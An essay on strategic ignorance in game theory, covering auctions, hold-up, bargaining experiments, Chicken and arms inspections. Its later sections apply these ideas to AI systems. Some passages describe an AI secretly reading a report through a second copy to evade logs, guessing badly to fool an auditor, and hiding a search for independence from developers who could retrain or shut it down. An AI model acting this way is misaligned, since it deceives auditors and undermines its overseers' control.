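Beth avoids information about her opponent's move, but knowing a fact about the outside world can be just as harmful. *Strategic Ignorance and Information Design* (Taneva and Wiseman, 2025) gives the example of a government agency that wants to find an internet supplier by auction. The agency needs one of two technical solutions, E or F, which are equally likely, but it lacks the expertise to work out which. It can publish a report on its operations that would let the bidders work out which one it needs.

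The two bidders are a small company and a large one. The small company, whose only client would be the agency, can invest before the auction in technology for E or for F. If it picks the right one, it can deliver cheaply and bid low. If it doesn't invest, its costs and its bid will be high. The large company has many other clients and will not invest in anything made specially for the agency, so it only has to choose between a high bid and a low one. In the table, the small company's payoff comes first.

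| Small company | Large company bids high | Large company bids low |
|---|---|---|
| Invests in the right solution | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Does not invest | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Invests in the wrong solution | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |

1. If both companies read the report, the small company should invest in the right solution whatever the large one bids, since 3 is more than 2 and 1 is more than 0. The large company foresees this and bids low, to get 1 instead of 0. The small company ends up with 1.
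2. If the small company openly leaves the report unread, any investment is a guess. Against a high bid, a guess is worth 1.5 on average, and against a low bid it is worth −0.5. Not investing is worth 2 and 0, so the small company doesn't invest.
3. The large company foresees this as well and bids high, to get 2 instead of 0. The small company also ends up with 2.

By not reading the report, the small company has raised its payoff from 1 to 2. If the large company were going to bid high regardless, reading the report would help the small company decide better and raise its payoff from 2 to 3. But the large company responds to an informed rival by bidding low, which reduces that payoff from 3 to 1. This loss of 2 outweighs the gain of 1 from the information, so reading would leave the small company worse off by 1.

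The small company could show that it hasn't read the report by submitting its bid before the report comes out, and it can safely read it after that. Until it bids, it must avoid finding out whether the agency needs E or F, because the large company would use the answer to predict the small company's investment. Both companies benefit at the agency's expense. The agency wanted low bids and the right solution, and its payoff falls from 1 to 0.

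The agency may not accept this. Taneva and Wiseman mainly study how a supplier of information should respond when the recipients can openly refuse it. The supplier can change the information so that the reluctant party gains more by looking, or it can give the other parties information that makes them respond more harshly to a refusal. The right to refuse can therefore leave all the recipients worse off than if none of them could refuse, and Taneva and Wiseman prove that this can happen even when the supplier wants to do as well as possible for them.

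They also describe an investment game in which players would choose to learn the whole truth if the only alternative were to learn nothing, but would refuse the partial information that best served the supplier's purposes. The players object only to receiving information that the supplier has designed to steer them.

### Investments, excuses and insurance

In the hold-up problem, the side with more bargaining power gains by not knowing something it could exploit. Suppose a software product is worth 10 to a business. By spending 3 on retraining its staff, the business can make the product worth either 20 or 30, with equal probability. The vendor then names a price, which the business can take or leave. A vendor that can see what the product is worth to the business will charge exactly that. The business would never recover its 3, so it doesn't retrain anyone, and the vendor gets 10. A vendor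 that cannot see the value does best to charge 20, which a retrained business will always pay. (It would pay 30 only half the time, for an average of 15.) The business then has an even chance of gaining 10, so retraining is worth 5 on average and costs 3. The vendor's ignorance raises its revenue from 10 to 20. The vendor must not learn how much this particular business values the product from before the business decides on retraining until the price is set. But it has to know the likely range of values to work out that it should charge 20.

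Even a seller who cannot see whether a buyer has invested may do better with imperfect information about him. In *Profiling and Hold-up Risk*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) study buyers who would expect to lose by investing if the seller charged the price she would set for someone who had invested. The seller cannot see whether a buyer has invested, but she can collect data on how costly it would be for him. A seller who knows that cost exactly earns no more than one who knows nothing about it, because buyers then invest only some of the time and she cannot tell when they have. She does best with a profile that is accurate enough to let her raise prices but wrong often enough to keep investment worthwhile. Nguyen and Tan conclude that firms may choose to limit the data they collect. In *Information control in the hold‐up problem*, Nguyen and Tan (2019) had already shown that a seller's information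 can be arranged to prevent lost sales without removing the buyer's reason to invest. Knowing less does not always help the seller, however. In *Information and the hold‐up problem*, Hermalin and Katz (2009) find conditions under which she loses by being able to observe the buyer's investment, and others under which she gains.

A firm that deals with a supplier at arm's length judges it by results and does not ask for explanations. Suppose the firm threatens to end the contract if a delivery is late. The contract is worth 10 to the supplier, and taking extra care costs 2 and cuts the chance of a late delivery from 50 percent to 10 percent. If the firm will carry out its threat, extra care saves the supplier 4 on average, so the supplier takes extra care. But if the firm can cheaply find out why a delivery was late, it may learn that the supplier is competent and would be expensive to replace.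 It will then forgive the delay, and a supplier that foresees this has no reason to take extra care. Crémer (1995), in *Arm's Length Relationships*, shows that cheaper information about an agent's performance can weaken incentives because it makes threats harder to commit to. To keep its threat credible, the firm has to avoid hearing the supplier's excuses until it has decided whether to renew, so it will sometimes drop a good supplier that was merely unlucky. It still wants to know whether the goods work and what other suppliers charge. Schelling sees a similar advantage in handing debts to a collection agency, since the debtors can no longer plead with the business. Crémer (2009), in *Arm's length relationships without moral hazard*, adds that cutting the flow of information can also strengthen an agent's incentive to reveal what it privately knows.

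Insurance can collapse if people learn too early who will suffer the loss, a problem that Taneva and Wiseman trace to Jack Hirshleifer's work in 1971, among others. Suppose two merchants each have a cargo worth 100 at sea, and they know that one of the ships has a leak and will sink, but not which. If they agree to share what arrives, each is sure of 50. If they find out which ship is leaking before they sign, the owner of the sound ship will refuse, leaving him with 100 and the other with nothing. Before the news comes, each still expects 50 on average, but a cautious merchant would rather have 50 for certain. If utility is the square root of money, the news lowers expected utility from 7.1 to 5. Finding out privately would not help, because each merchant would suspect that the other was willing to share only because his own ship was leaking. Both therefore prefer not to know which ship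 is leaking until they have signed, provided they can't do anything about the leak. If a warning would let the crew repair it for 20, each merchant would prefer to hear it even without insurance, since he would then end up with either 100 or 80, though it would be better still to sign first and then find out.

An agent may even benefit from not knowing something about their own interests. Taneva and Wiseman cite work by Inga Deimen and Dezső Szalay on an expert who advises a decision-maker with somewhat different aims. The expert does best when they only partly know which choice would serve their own interests, because their advice is then more credible.

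### What the ignorant party has to know

The small company has to know the payoffs in the table, including the large company's, to see that it should leave the report unread. Suppose it is unsure whether the large company can afford to bid low. If the large company can't, it will bid high in any case, and the small company gets 3 by reading the report and 2 by not reading it. If the large company can, the small company gets 1 by reading and 2 by not reading. If both cases are equally likely, the small company can expect 2 whether or not it reads the report. But if it first finds out about its rival's costs, it can read the report when reading would help and leave it unread when reading would hurt. It can then expect 2.5, so the research into its rival is worth 0.5.

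Beth also has to know a lot before she decides not to look. If she were wrong in thinking that Adam knew of her decision, he might still ask for 99, and her demand for 50 would leave her with nothing. She would gain from learning how people like Adam usually divide money. If custom gave 60 to whoever chose first, she should ask for 40.

An agent that is good at inference may have to avoid clues to a fact as well as the fact itself. If Beth studied Adam so closely that she could predict his exact demand, and he knew it, he could ask for 99 and count on her to foresee it, leaving her no better off than if she had looked. The small company would have the same problem if it could infer the agency's needs from old contracts or job advertisements. The exception could therefore be wider for a more capable agent. But clues to Adam's demand matter only until Beth has made hers, and clues to the agency's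 needs matter only until the small company has submitted its bid. In the meantime, the company still has good reason to learn about new technology, its own costs and the customers it might serve next.

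## Does ignorance help if nobody can verify it?

Beth's decision not to look at Adam's demand helps her only because he learns of it before he chooses what to ask for. If she decides in private, her decision can't affect his demand. Looking can then only help her, so he expects her to look and asks for 99. Beth must also be unable to change her mind. If she announces that she won't look but still can after he makes his demand, she will want to look, and he will foresee that. Taneva and Wiseman assume both conditions in their model, where the other players observe the choice not to look and nobody can reverse it. If either condition fails, looking is never worse than not looking, as is true for an agent acting alone.

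The small company in the procurement auction is more tempted to cheat, because secretly reading the agency's report would raise its payoff by 1 whatever the large company bids. Reading the report hurts the small company only if the large company finds out, or guesses, and switches to a low bid. In *Common Knowledge, Ambiguity, and the Value of Information in Games*, Liu constructs a game with the same payoffs as the auction. A player gets 2 if uninformed, 1 if everyone knows that she is informed, and 3 if she is informed and her opponent wrongly believes that she isn't.

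If a seller can't see how much a buyer has chosen to learn, her best outcome can turn into her worst. *Learning Before Trading* (Ravid, Roesler and Szentes, 2021) studies a buyer who can learn for free what a product is worth to her before a seller names a price. Its value to her is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If she learns the exact value, he charges 0.5 and she gains 0.125 on average. She could instead choose a rough estimate that makes the seller earn the same at any price from about 0.2 to about 0.715. If he can see how much she has chosen to learn, he may as well charge 0.2, and she always buys, for an average gain of 0.3. If he can't see it, a low price is no longer stable, because she would want to check more closely whether the product was worth that price. He then charges 0.715, and she gains only about 0.04.

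### Neyman's argument

Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, objected to the usual way of showing that knowledge can hurt a player, which compares a game in which the player is informed with one in which he isn't. Because everyone knows which game they are playing, the comparison changes both what the player knows and what the others know about him. Neyman argued for placing both situations inside one larger game, in which the others' information stays the same. If only one player's information improves in that game, he cannot be worse off.

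In the auction, for example, suppose chance decides whether the small company gets to read the report, and the large company knows only the probability r that this happened. As before, the small company invests only if it has read the report. A high bid is then worth 2(1 − r) to the large company and a low bid is worth r, so the large company bids high if r is below 2/3.

| Probability that the small company has read the report | Large company's bid | Small company's payoff if it has read it | Small company's payoff if it has not |
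|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | High | 3 | 2 |
| Above 2/3 | Low | 1 | 0 |

In both rows, the small company does better by 1 if it has read the report. In general, more information gives a player a broader set of strategies (Gossner 2010, *Ability and knowledge*). A broader set cannot hurt as long as the other players' behaviour stays fixed.

Neyman's argument refutes the idea that learning is harmful in itself. Lehrer and Rosenberg (2003), in *Information and Its Value in Zero-Sum Repeated Games*, take his point to be that a player might refuse information because others would know he was receiving it. The argument doesn't refute strategic ignorance, because it holds r fixed, while a party that publicly refuses information is trying to change r. If the small company can bring r down from 1 to 0, its payoff rises from 1 to 2. The table also shows that a company that hasn't read the report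 but can't convince its rival of this gets 0, which is less than it would get by reading the report openly.

Even public ignorance helps only in some games. Lehrer and Rosenberg note that more information never hurts a player in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss. *Positive value of information in games* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 2003) shows that everyone benefits from more information when one outcome is best for all the players. Strategic ignorance can help only when interests are partly shared and partly opposed, as in most bargaining. Liu adds an exception to Neyman's result. Players who use a range of probabilities and judge each option by its worst case may refuse even secret information, for the same reason that the committee voted not to hear which urn the coin had picked.

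### What people do when others can and cannot see

Poulsen and Roos tested the importance of visibility with students at the University of Copenhagen. Each student played 15 rounds, dividing 100 points with a randomly chosen partner each time. In one version, before making his demand, the first mover learned whether the second mover had chosen to see it. In another, the second mover's choice stayed hidden.

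| | First mover knows the choice | Choice stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Second movers who chose not to look | 70.7% | 18.2% |
| Their average earnings when they did not look | 46.3 | 21.4 |
| Their average earnings when they looked | 31.2 | 33.7 |
| First mover's average demand, second mover not looking | 49.6 | 59.9 |
| First mover's average demand, second mover looking | 63.3 | 59.9 |

Fewer than 40 percent of second movers chose public ignorance at first, but more than 85 percent did towards the end. Most of those whose choice was hidden looked from the start. In a third version, second movers decided whether to look only after the first mover had made his demand, when refusing to look could no longer influence him. Only 11.2 percent refused.

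But ignorance was worth less than the theory predicts. Second movers gained about 15 points by publicly not looking, instead of the predicted 49. First movers who knew that the other would look asked for 63 on average, rather than the predicted 99. They had good reason not to ask for more, because in a version with no choice about looking, 70 percent of second movers who faced a demand for 80 asked for more than the remaining 20, which left both players with nothing.

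*Strategic Ignorance in Bargaining* (Conrads and Irlenbusch, 2011) reports a weaker contrast in an experiment with 592 participants in Cologne. A proposer offers one of two ways to share some money, and a responder accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Option A always gives the proposer 6 euros, more than the other option. A random draw determines whether option A is also better for the responder or leaves the responder with only 1 euro. The responder knows the result of the draw. When the experimenters kept proposers from knowing it, 15 of 16 responders accepted the unfair offer of 1 euro, compared with 11 of 16 when proposers knew.

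Other proposers could choose whether to find out. When responders would see this choice, 24 percent stayed ignorant, compared with 12 percent when they wouldn't. Visibility seems to have mattered, but most proposers looked in both versions. Responders accepted 58 percent of unfair offers from visibly ignorant proposers and 40 percent from informed ones, but with groups of 12 and 35, this difference could easily be due to chance. When the computer blocked half of all attempts to look, responders couldn't tell whether an ignorant proposer had wanted to know, and the gap was wider, at 68 versus 40 percent.

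Ignorance seems to have worked here by reducing blame. Responders knew for certain the proposer was ignorant, and some doubt about the motive made them more forgiving. But Beth's motive doesn't affect Adam's calculation, as long as he is sure she won't see his demand.

### How good does the proof have to be?

Others often see only imperfect evidence of what a party has done. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in the observation removes the advantage of moving first. The same can happen to a party that refuses information. Suppose an auditor tells the large company whether the small one has read the report, and is right 95 percent of the time. If the large company were sure that its rival hadn't read it, it would attribute any contrary finding to auditor error and bid high, so the small company could safely read the report. Unless the companies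 sometimes choose at random, the only stable outcome is that the small one reads the report and the large one bids low, whatever the auditor finds.

But van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on excluding random choices. If players can choose randomly, his game always has a stable outcome close to the one under perfect observation, as long as the noise is small. In the auction, the small company could read the report about 10 percent of the time. The large company would bid high every time the auditor found that its rival hadn't read the report, and 44 percent of the time when the auditor found that it had. The small company would then get 1.94 on average, almost the 2 it would get with perfect proof. The experiment in *Perfect versus imperfect observability* also found no support for Bagwell's prediction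 among experienced players. Proof with a small error rate may therefore be good enough, though the theory also allows an outcome in which it is useless.

A small cost of checking can be as serious as an error. *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Vardy, 2013) shows that in many standard games, if the second mover must pay even a little to observe the first mover's action, both players earn what they would if that action were unobservable. The second mover has no reason to pay for a check when it is already sure of the result, so the first mover expects no check and has no reason to act as if watched. A party that wants others to respond to its ignorance should therefore make the evidence free to check and hard to miss.

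### Could an AI prove that it has not looked?

Suppose an AI system prepares the small company's bid. It doesn't open the report, but it can guess from the agency's old contracts and job advertisements whether the agency needs E or F. It guesses correctly with probability p, and the large company knows this.

1. Investing on the strength of the guess is worth 3p to the small company against a high bid and 3p − 2 against a low one. Not investing is worth 2 and 0. The AI will therefore invest if p is above 2/3.
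2. Once it expects an investment, the large company bids low, which earns it 1 instead of 0 whether or not the guess is right.
3. The small company gets 3p − 2. If p is 0.9, that is 0.7, which is less than the 1 it would get if the AI openly read the report.

An AI that can already infer most of an answer may thus have a reason to learn the rest. It can benefit from leaving the report unread even if it isn't completely ignorant, since at p = 0.6 it would still not invest. But the large company has to believe that p is that low. If the large company overestimates how much the AI can infer, it will bid low against a company that hasn't invested, and the small company will get nothing.

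An AI might also find it easy to cheat. It could open a file in a fraction of a second, or have a second copy of itself read the report and send back only a recommendation. Complete logs from the first copy would record the recommendation, but not necessarily what it was based on. An AI gains as much as a human manager from secretly reading the report, but it may have more ways to do so, and its rivals know that.

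An AI's ignorance could be much easier to prove than a person's in some respects. Nobody can search a manager's memory or rule out that someone dropped a hint over lunch. An AI's developer can run it on a machine with no outside connection, record every file and message that reaches it, and let an outside auditor inspect the machine and the records. The developer could also use a copy of the system saved before anyone wrote the report. That copy cannot have read the report, and the auditor can confirm this without understanding how the system reasons. Keeping the machine sealed until the bid is in would also prevent the AI from reversing the choice not to know, without relying on its self-control.

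These methods show what information reached the system, but not what it has worked out. Reading a trained neural network's code doesn't reveal this either, because the network's knowledge is stored in a vast array of numbers rather than in readable lines. An auditor could ask the AI to guess between E and F, but an AI that gains by seeming ignorant has a reason to guess badly. An inspection may also reveal things that the company wants to hide, such as the lowest price it would accept. If both companies trust the auditor, the auditor can avoid this by reporting only whether the AI has seen the document.

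The developer can most easily prove that an AI is ignorant of a fact when the fact is specific, comes from one known source and matters only for a short time. To prove that an AI is ignorant of a whole subject, the developer would have to account for everything relevant that it had ever read, and for everything it could infer. An AI can credibly avoid one unpublished report much more easily than all knowledge of the internet business.

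### When others assume the worst

If a party says nothing, others may not believe that it is ignorant. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, showed that buyers will expect any information a salesman withholds to be unfavourable to his product. This happens through a process economists call "unravelling". Suppose a used machine is equally likely to be worth 0, 50 or 100, and its seller knows the value and can prove it for free. If every seller stayed silent, buyers would pay the average value of 50, so a seller whose machine is worth 100 will prove it. Buyers will then pay only 25 for a machine whose seller is silent, because it must be worth 0 or 50, so a seller whose machine is worth 50 will prove that too. Only sellers of worthless machines stay silent, and buyers therefore take silence to mean that a machine is worthless.

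Duke University's *Disclosure models* (2025) credits the result to Milgrom and Sanford Grossman, who reached it independently, and gives its two main conditions. Disclosure must cost nothing, and the audience must know that the party has the information. Even then, silence isn't always a bad sign in practice. Bond and Zeng (2018) cite a study in which restaurants with the highest hygiene ratings did not disclose them, while those just below did, to stand out from the rest.

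The second condition is a particular problem for an AI that people expect to know everything. If buyers think there is an even chance that the seller has never tested the machine, they will pay 37.5 when the seller is silent, because many silent sellers don't know the result. If they are 98 percent sure that the seller has tested it, they will pay only about 3. An AI seller that hadn't tested the machine, and couldn't prove that it hadn't, would then get about 3 for something worth 50 on average. It could expect about 51 if it tested the machine and proved the result whenever it was good, so it would have a strong reason to test.

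Proof that it hadn't tested the machine would restore the price to 50. But by the same reasoning, if an AI can easily show that it hasn't looked at something, and would benefit from showing it, others will take a failure to do so as a sign that it has looked. Better logs and audits would therefore help an AI that is ignorant, and make it harder for one that has looked to pass as ignorant by keeping quiet.

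## Does a dominant party need ignorance to resist threats?

An AI that others expect to foresee their every move is in much the same position as Beth when Adam knows that she will see his demand. In *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves*, the political scientist Steven Brams considers the extreme case of an ordinary person playing against an all-knowing being. In Chicken, the ordinary driver goes straight. The all-knowing driver foresees this and has to swerve, because a crash would be worse. Brams calls this the paradox of omniscience.

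There are 78 games in which two players have two choices each and rank the four outcomes without ties. The paradox arises in Chicken and five others. In two more, the players can no longer reach an outcome they would both prefer. In all eight, foresight causes harm only because the opponent knows about it.

Foresight that others know about can also be an advantage. Brams and Kilgour (2017), in *Stabilizing Unstable Outcomes in Prediction Games*, find eight other games in which one player's ability to predict leads to a compromise that would otherwise be unstable. They use one to describe the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. In their game, the Soviet Union can withdraw its missiles or keep them in place, and the United States can blockade Cuba or bomb the missile sites. The Soviet payoff for withdrawing is 3 under a blockade and 2 under an air strike, while the payoff for keeping the missiles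 is 4 under a blockade and 1 under a strike. Suppose the Americans predict the Soviet choice correctly with probability p, blockading if they expect a withdrawal and bombing if they don't. Withdrawing is then worth 2 + p and keeping the missiles is worth 4 − 3p, so the Soviets do better to withdraw if p is above one half.

Foresight helps the United States here because it would rather bomb the missiles than let them stay. In Chicken, an opponent can exploit the all-knowing driver's foresight by standing firm, because the driver would rather yield than crash.

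### Can power override the paradox?

In *Superior Beings* (2007), Brams also considers omnipotence, which he defines as being able to keep moving after the other player has to stop. He finds that it can override the effects of omniscience. His argument uses different rules, which the textbook chapter *Theory of Moves* sets out. Play starts at one of the four outcomes, the players take turns to stay or switch, and only the position where they stop counts. Suppose the all-knowing driver has yielded to a rival who is going straight. He can now switch to going straight as well, so the rival has to swerve or accept a crash, and swerves. An ordinary driver might worry that the rival would later switch back and restart the cycle, but a driver who can outlast the rival has less reason to worry.

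Jordan (2023), in *Game theory and omniscience*, objects that this does not resolve the paradox in "normal games", and adds that omniscience is not the only divine property that can be a strategic weakness. Brams himself calls his version of game theory nonstandard. In the standard version, each driver chooses once and neither can undo a crash. Jordan seems right about two cars on a road. Brams's rules suit a long crisis better, since governments can approach a war and still retreat. Even then, a party needs the strength to keep going, and according to the textbook, this power doesn't always benefit whoever has it.

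### How much does a crash have to hurt?

A dominant party is one that loses little if a conflict with a weaker party is carried through. This version of Chicken, with illustrative payoffs, shows why such a party may not need ignorance. Winning is worth 4 to each driver, both swerving is worth 3, and yielding to a driver who goes straight is worth 2. A crash is worth 0 to the rival and x to the driver who is choosing whether to get information. A crash would be a disaster for that driver if x is low, but bearable if x is higher.

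1. Suppose x is below 2 and the rival knows that the driver will see and react to the rival's move. The rival goes straight, since the driver would rather yield for 2 than crash for x. The driver gets 2.
2. Suppose instead that the rival knows the driver can't see the move. There is now an equilibrium in which both choose at random. If the rival goes straight with probability q, swerving is worth 3 − q to the driver and going straight is worth 4(1 − q) + xq. These are equal when q = 1/(3 − x), so the driver gets 3 − 1/(3 − x).
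3. Suppose x is above 2. Going straight is now better for the driver whatever the rival does. The rival can work this out and swerves, so the driver gets 4 with or without information.

| Value of a crash to the driver (x) | Payoff if seen to react | Payoff if known to be uninformed | Gain from ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

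The third column shows only the equilibrium in which both drivers randomise. When x is below 2, there are two others, in which one driver goes straight and the other swerves, so an uninformed driver could end up with 4 or 2, depending on what each driver expects of the other. The payoff in the third column falls as a crash becomes less harmful, because a driver who fears a crash less is more tempted to go straight and will remain willing to swerve only if the rival goes straight more often.

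At x = 0, ignorance raises the driver's payoff from 2 to 2.67. In this example, a driver strong enough to raise x above 2 would do better, getting 4 without having to avoid any information.

But the rival has to know that the driver is strong. Suppose x is really 3, but the rival thinks there is a 60 percent chance that it is 0. If the driver can see the rival's move, the rival expects 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 from going straight and only 2 from swerving, so it goes straight. They crash, and the driver gets 3 instead of 4. If the rival knew that the driver couldn't see, it would expect the driver to go straight at least 40 percent of the time, because a strong driver always does. Going straight would then be worth at most 2.4 to the rival, less than swerving, so the rival would swerve. A strong party that others think is probably weak can still gain from ignorance, but it could gain just as much by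 proving its strength, without giving up any information.

### When knowing more helps the stronger side

One driver can exploit the other's knowledge because both lose from a crash. In a zero-sum game, by contrast, more information never hurts a player, and *Evaluating Information in Zero-Sum Games with Incomplete Information on Both Sides* finds that this is true even when each side has private information. A player in such a game can guarantee a certain result whatever the opponent does, so the guarantee holds even if the opponent knows what the player has learned.

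Suppose a guard must protect one of two gates and a thief must choose one to enter. Without information, the guard catches the thief half the time. With a camera that shows which gate the thief is approaching, the guard always catches the thief, even if the thief knows about the camera. A dominant party that only wants to defeat its opponents would likewise have no reason to avoid information about them. Most threats are different, however, because carrying them out leaves both sides worse off.

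Bargaining mixes conflict with shared interests. In *Knowledge of Opponents' Power in Power-Asymmetric Negotiations*, Wong (2015) had 224 students in London negotiate job contracts in pairs. They earned money according to the points they won on six issues, such as salary and holidays. If a pair failed to agree, the employer still got 6,000 points and the employee only 1,200, so the employer depended much less on a deal. Wong varied whether each side knew the other's fallback points, with 28 pairs in each of the four versions. Nobody knew whether the other side had been told.

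| Who knew the other's fallback | Employer's share | Employee's share | Total points for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 47.5% | 52.5% | 16,929 |
| Employer only | 53.9% | 46.1% | 16,086 |
| Employee only | 51.6% | 48.4% | 17,964 |
| Both | 54.8% | 45.2% | 15,789 |

Employers who knew nothing about the employee's fallback got slightly less than half, despite being in the stronger position. They guessed, on average, that the employee would get 5,690 points without a deal, close to their own 6,000. When they learned the truth, their share rose by about six percentage points. Employees who learned the employer's fallback got a smaller share than those who did not. Knowing the other side's fallback seems to have made employers more demanding and employees less so.

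But informed employers took a larger share of a smaller total. Wong suggests this may be because they pushed for a bigger share and paid less attention to trades that would help both sides. Multiplying the average shares by the average totals gives a rough estimate of the employer's result. If the employee knew nothing, learning the employee's fallback raised the employer's result from about 8,000 points to about 8,700. If the employee was already informed, it lowered the employer's result from about 9,300 to about 8,600. Knowledge can therefore hurt even a strong party, but this is not a case of strategic ignorance, since the employees did not know what the employers knew. A more careful employer could have kept looking for good trades after learning that the employee had a poor fallback.

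An information advantage can also last. In *Is Knowledge Power?*, Ananthakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues (2024) study players who choose learning algorithms to play the same game repeatedly. If one player starts with perfect knowledge of the game, there is always an equilibrium in which that player does as well as if it had committed first to its best strategy. In some games, a partly informed opponent can never reach that benchmark, however long they play. When both players start uncertain, better information does not by itself decide who gets this advantage. The result concerns knowledge of the game rather than advance sight of an opponent's move, so it doesn't contradict Brams. It does give a powerful agent a reason to study its opponents thoroughly.

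### Weak parties that threaten strong ones

Hostage-takers, ransomware groups and small nuclear states all threaten much stronger parties. They can do this because x depends on how much the stronger party would lose from the particular threat compared with giving in, and the size of its army or budget doesn't determine that.

A ransomware group breaks into an organisation's computers, locks the files and demands money to unlock them. Suppose it demands 2 million from a hospital that would lose 10 million in repairs and cancelled operations if it refused. The hospital may have a hundred times the group's staff and money, but it is not dominant in this conflict. If it had tested copies of its files on a separate system, refusing might cost only 1 million, and it would do better not to pay. (The copies would not help if the group had also stolen patient records and threatened to publish them.)

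Ignorance would do little to protect the hospital, which will inevitably notice that its computers have stopped working. It could refuse to read the demand, but this would help only if the group knew beforehand that it would refuse, and a group that attacks hundreds of organisations may not care much about one that never answers. The hospital gains more by learning which weaknesses such groups exploit, where its own data is, and whether its backups work. That information can raise x enough to make the threat fail.

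A government facing hostage-takers has a similar problem. Having an army doesn't make the death of a hostage any less terrible. If the hostage-takers knew that the government could not hear their demands, they would have less reason to take hostages for money, although they might still do it for publicity. But a government that cut itself off would find it harder to learn where the hostages were and whether a rescue could succeed. A credible policy of no concessions would remove the same incentive without requiring ignorance.

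These cases show that general superiority is not enough to make a party threat-resistant, that is, a party others gain nothing by threatening. A party could dominate a rival in one dispute and be vulnerable to the same rival in another. They don't establish that strong parties need to avoid knowledge.

### Why powerful states' threats fail

Strong states often struggle to make their own threats work. Cebul and colleagues cite a review of 15 prominent American attempts at coercion that found no complete successes and more failures than partial successes. In *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, the political scientist Todd Sechser argues that greater military power encourages states to make larger and riskier demands.

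Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, and the stronger one would win a war with probability 0.6. It knows only that a war would cost the weaker state between 0 and 40, with every amount equally likely. The weaker state will concede up to 60 plus its cost of war.

- If war would cost the stronger state 20, it does best to demand 70. The weaker state refuses 25 percent of the time, and the stronger one can expect 62.5.
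- If war would cost the stronger state nothing, it does best to demand 80. The weaker state now refuses half the time, and the stronger one can expect 70.
- If the stronger state knew exactly how much war would cost the weaker one, it could demand the most that its opponent would concede. It would get 80 on average without fighting.

Learning the weaker state's cost of war is therefore worth 17.5 in the first case and 10 in the second. Power reduces the value of this information, because war is a better alternative for a state whose own cost of war is low, but the information remains valuable.

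Sechser's historical example is the Soviet Union's attempt to get territory from Finland in 1939. Soviet negotiators tried for months to find out how much the Finns would concede, at one point repeatedly asking about islands on a map. The Finns saw what the negotiators were doing and refused to help. Stalin underestimated the losses a war would bring. The Soviet Union attacked and eventually gained more territory than it had first demanded, but perhaps 127,000 of its soldiers died.

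In *Goliath's Curse* (2010), Sechser adds that a weak state may resist because giving in would damage its reputation and invite further demands. A strong state that understood this could ask for less or offer something in return, but Sechser argues that its military strength makes it harder to get the information it needs to do so. This is evidence against the idea that power makes knowledge unnecessary, though it comes from disputes between governments. Sechser's *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (2011), a dataset of 210 threats, leaves out rebels and terrorist groups, so it cannot show how often hostage-takers succeed.

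### A strong state that gains by not inspecting

A strong party benefits from ignorance in at least one case. In *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, Baliga and Sjöström (2008) study a big power facing a small one that may be trying to acquire advanced weapons. If inspectors find that the small power is unarmed, the big power may attack it, so a small power that expects inspections has a strong reason to arm itself. This contradicts the usual view that inspections promote peace.

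An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. The big power gains 2 by attacking the small state if it is unarmed. If the small state is armed, the big power loses 4 by leaving it alone and 7 by attacking. The small state loses 1 by arming itself. If attacked, it loses 10 if it is unarmed and 5 if it is armed.

1. With inspections, the big power attacks only if it finds no weapons. The small state arms itself to avoid this, and the big power loses 4.
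2. Without inspections, the small state can't always be unarmed, because the big power would attack. It can't always be armed either, because the big power would then never attack and the weapons would be a waste of money. In equilibrium, the small state arms itself 40 percent of the time and the big power attacks 20 percent of the time. The big power loses 1.6 on average.

The big power saves 2.4 by refusing to look. The small state loses 2 instead of 1, because it now sometimes suffers an attack. Baliga and Sjöström likewise find cases where ambiguity helps the big power and hurts the small one, though in others it helps both. The big power should still insist on inspections if weapons are so expensive that the small state wouldn't build them even with inspectors in the country.

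Baliga and Sjöström's full model includes big powers with different preferences. Some would never attack and others always would, so neither kind needs the inspectors' report, and both prefer the ambiguity that discourages the small state from arming. Only the opportunists in between want to know whether it is armed. Weak states also maintain ambiguity for their own reasons. Saddam Hussein reportedly refused to remove all doubt about whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction because he thought doing so would encourage his enemies to attack.

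Others fear what the big power would do with the information, and this fear could grow as a party becomes stronger. Dominance may therefore remove one reason for ignorance and create another. If the big power in the example could convincingly promise not to attack an unarmed state, the small state would not need weapons, and the big power could inspect freely without losing anything. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that power makes threats more believable but promises of restraint less so, and that a powerful state therefore needs a reputation for restraint. An AI that could exploit almost anything it learned would face the same difficulty. It might choose not to look for a particular weakness if looking would make others arm themselves, but it could still study subjects that nobody feared it would exploit.

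### Before an AI is dominant, and among equals

An AI is likely to be vulnerable before it is powerful, if it ever becomes powerful. Its developers can switch it off or retrain it, and other organisations may control the computers and money it needs. In the illustration, a crash could be worth much less than 0 to such an AI. If a crash were worth −7 (x = −7), the AI would get 2 when others saw it react to their moves, and 2.9 in the random equilibrium when they knew it was uninformed. The gain from ignorance is greatest for the party that a conflict would hurt most.

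But a weak AI would also struggle to stay ignorant, because developers decide what goes into its training and can show it a threat directly. Unlike the wife in Schelling's example, it could not hang up the telephone. It would also have a strong reason to seek knowledge that made it less dependent on others, because its payoff jumps to 4 once x is above 2 and others know it. Seeking that knowledge openly is risky because a stronger party may respond by attacking, as the small state in Baliga and Sjöström's model shows. A weak AI might therefore avoid some information for a time, or try to hide its search.

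Two AIs of equal power could remain in this position indefinitely. Suppose a crash is worth 0 to both, and one AI is known to predict the other's choice correctly with probability p and to act on its prediction. If the other AI goes straight, it gets 4 when the prediction is right and 0 when it is wrong, for an average of 4p. If it swerves, it averages 2p + 3(1 − p), or 3 − p. It should therefore go straight once p is above 0.6, so the paradox doesn't require anything close to omniscience. An imperfect predictor can also do worse than a perfect one. At p = 0.8, the predictor yields 80 percent of the time and crashes the other 20 percent, for an average of 1.6 instead of 2.

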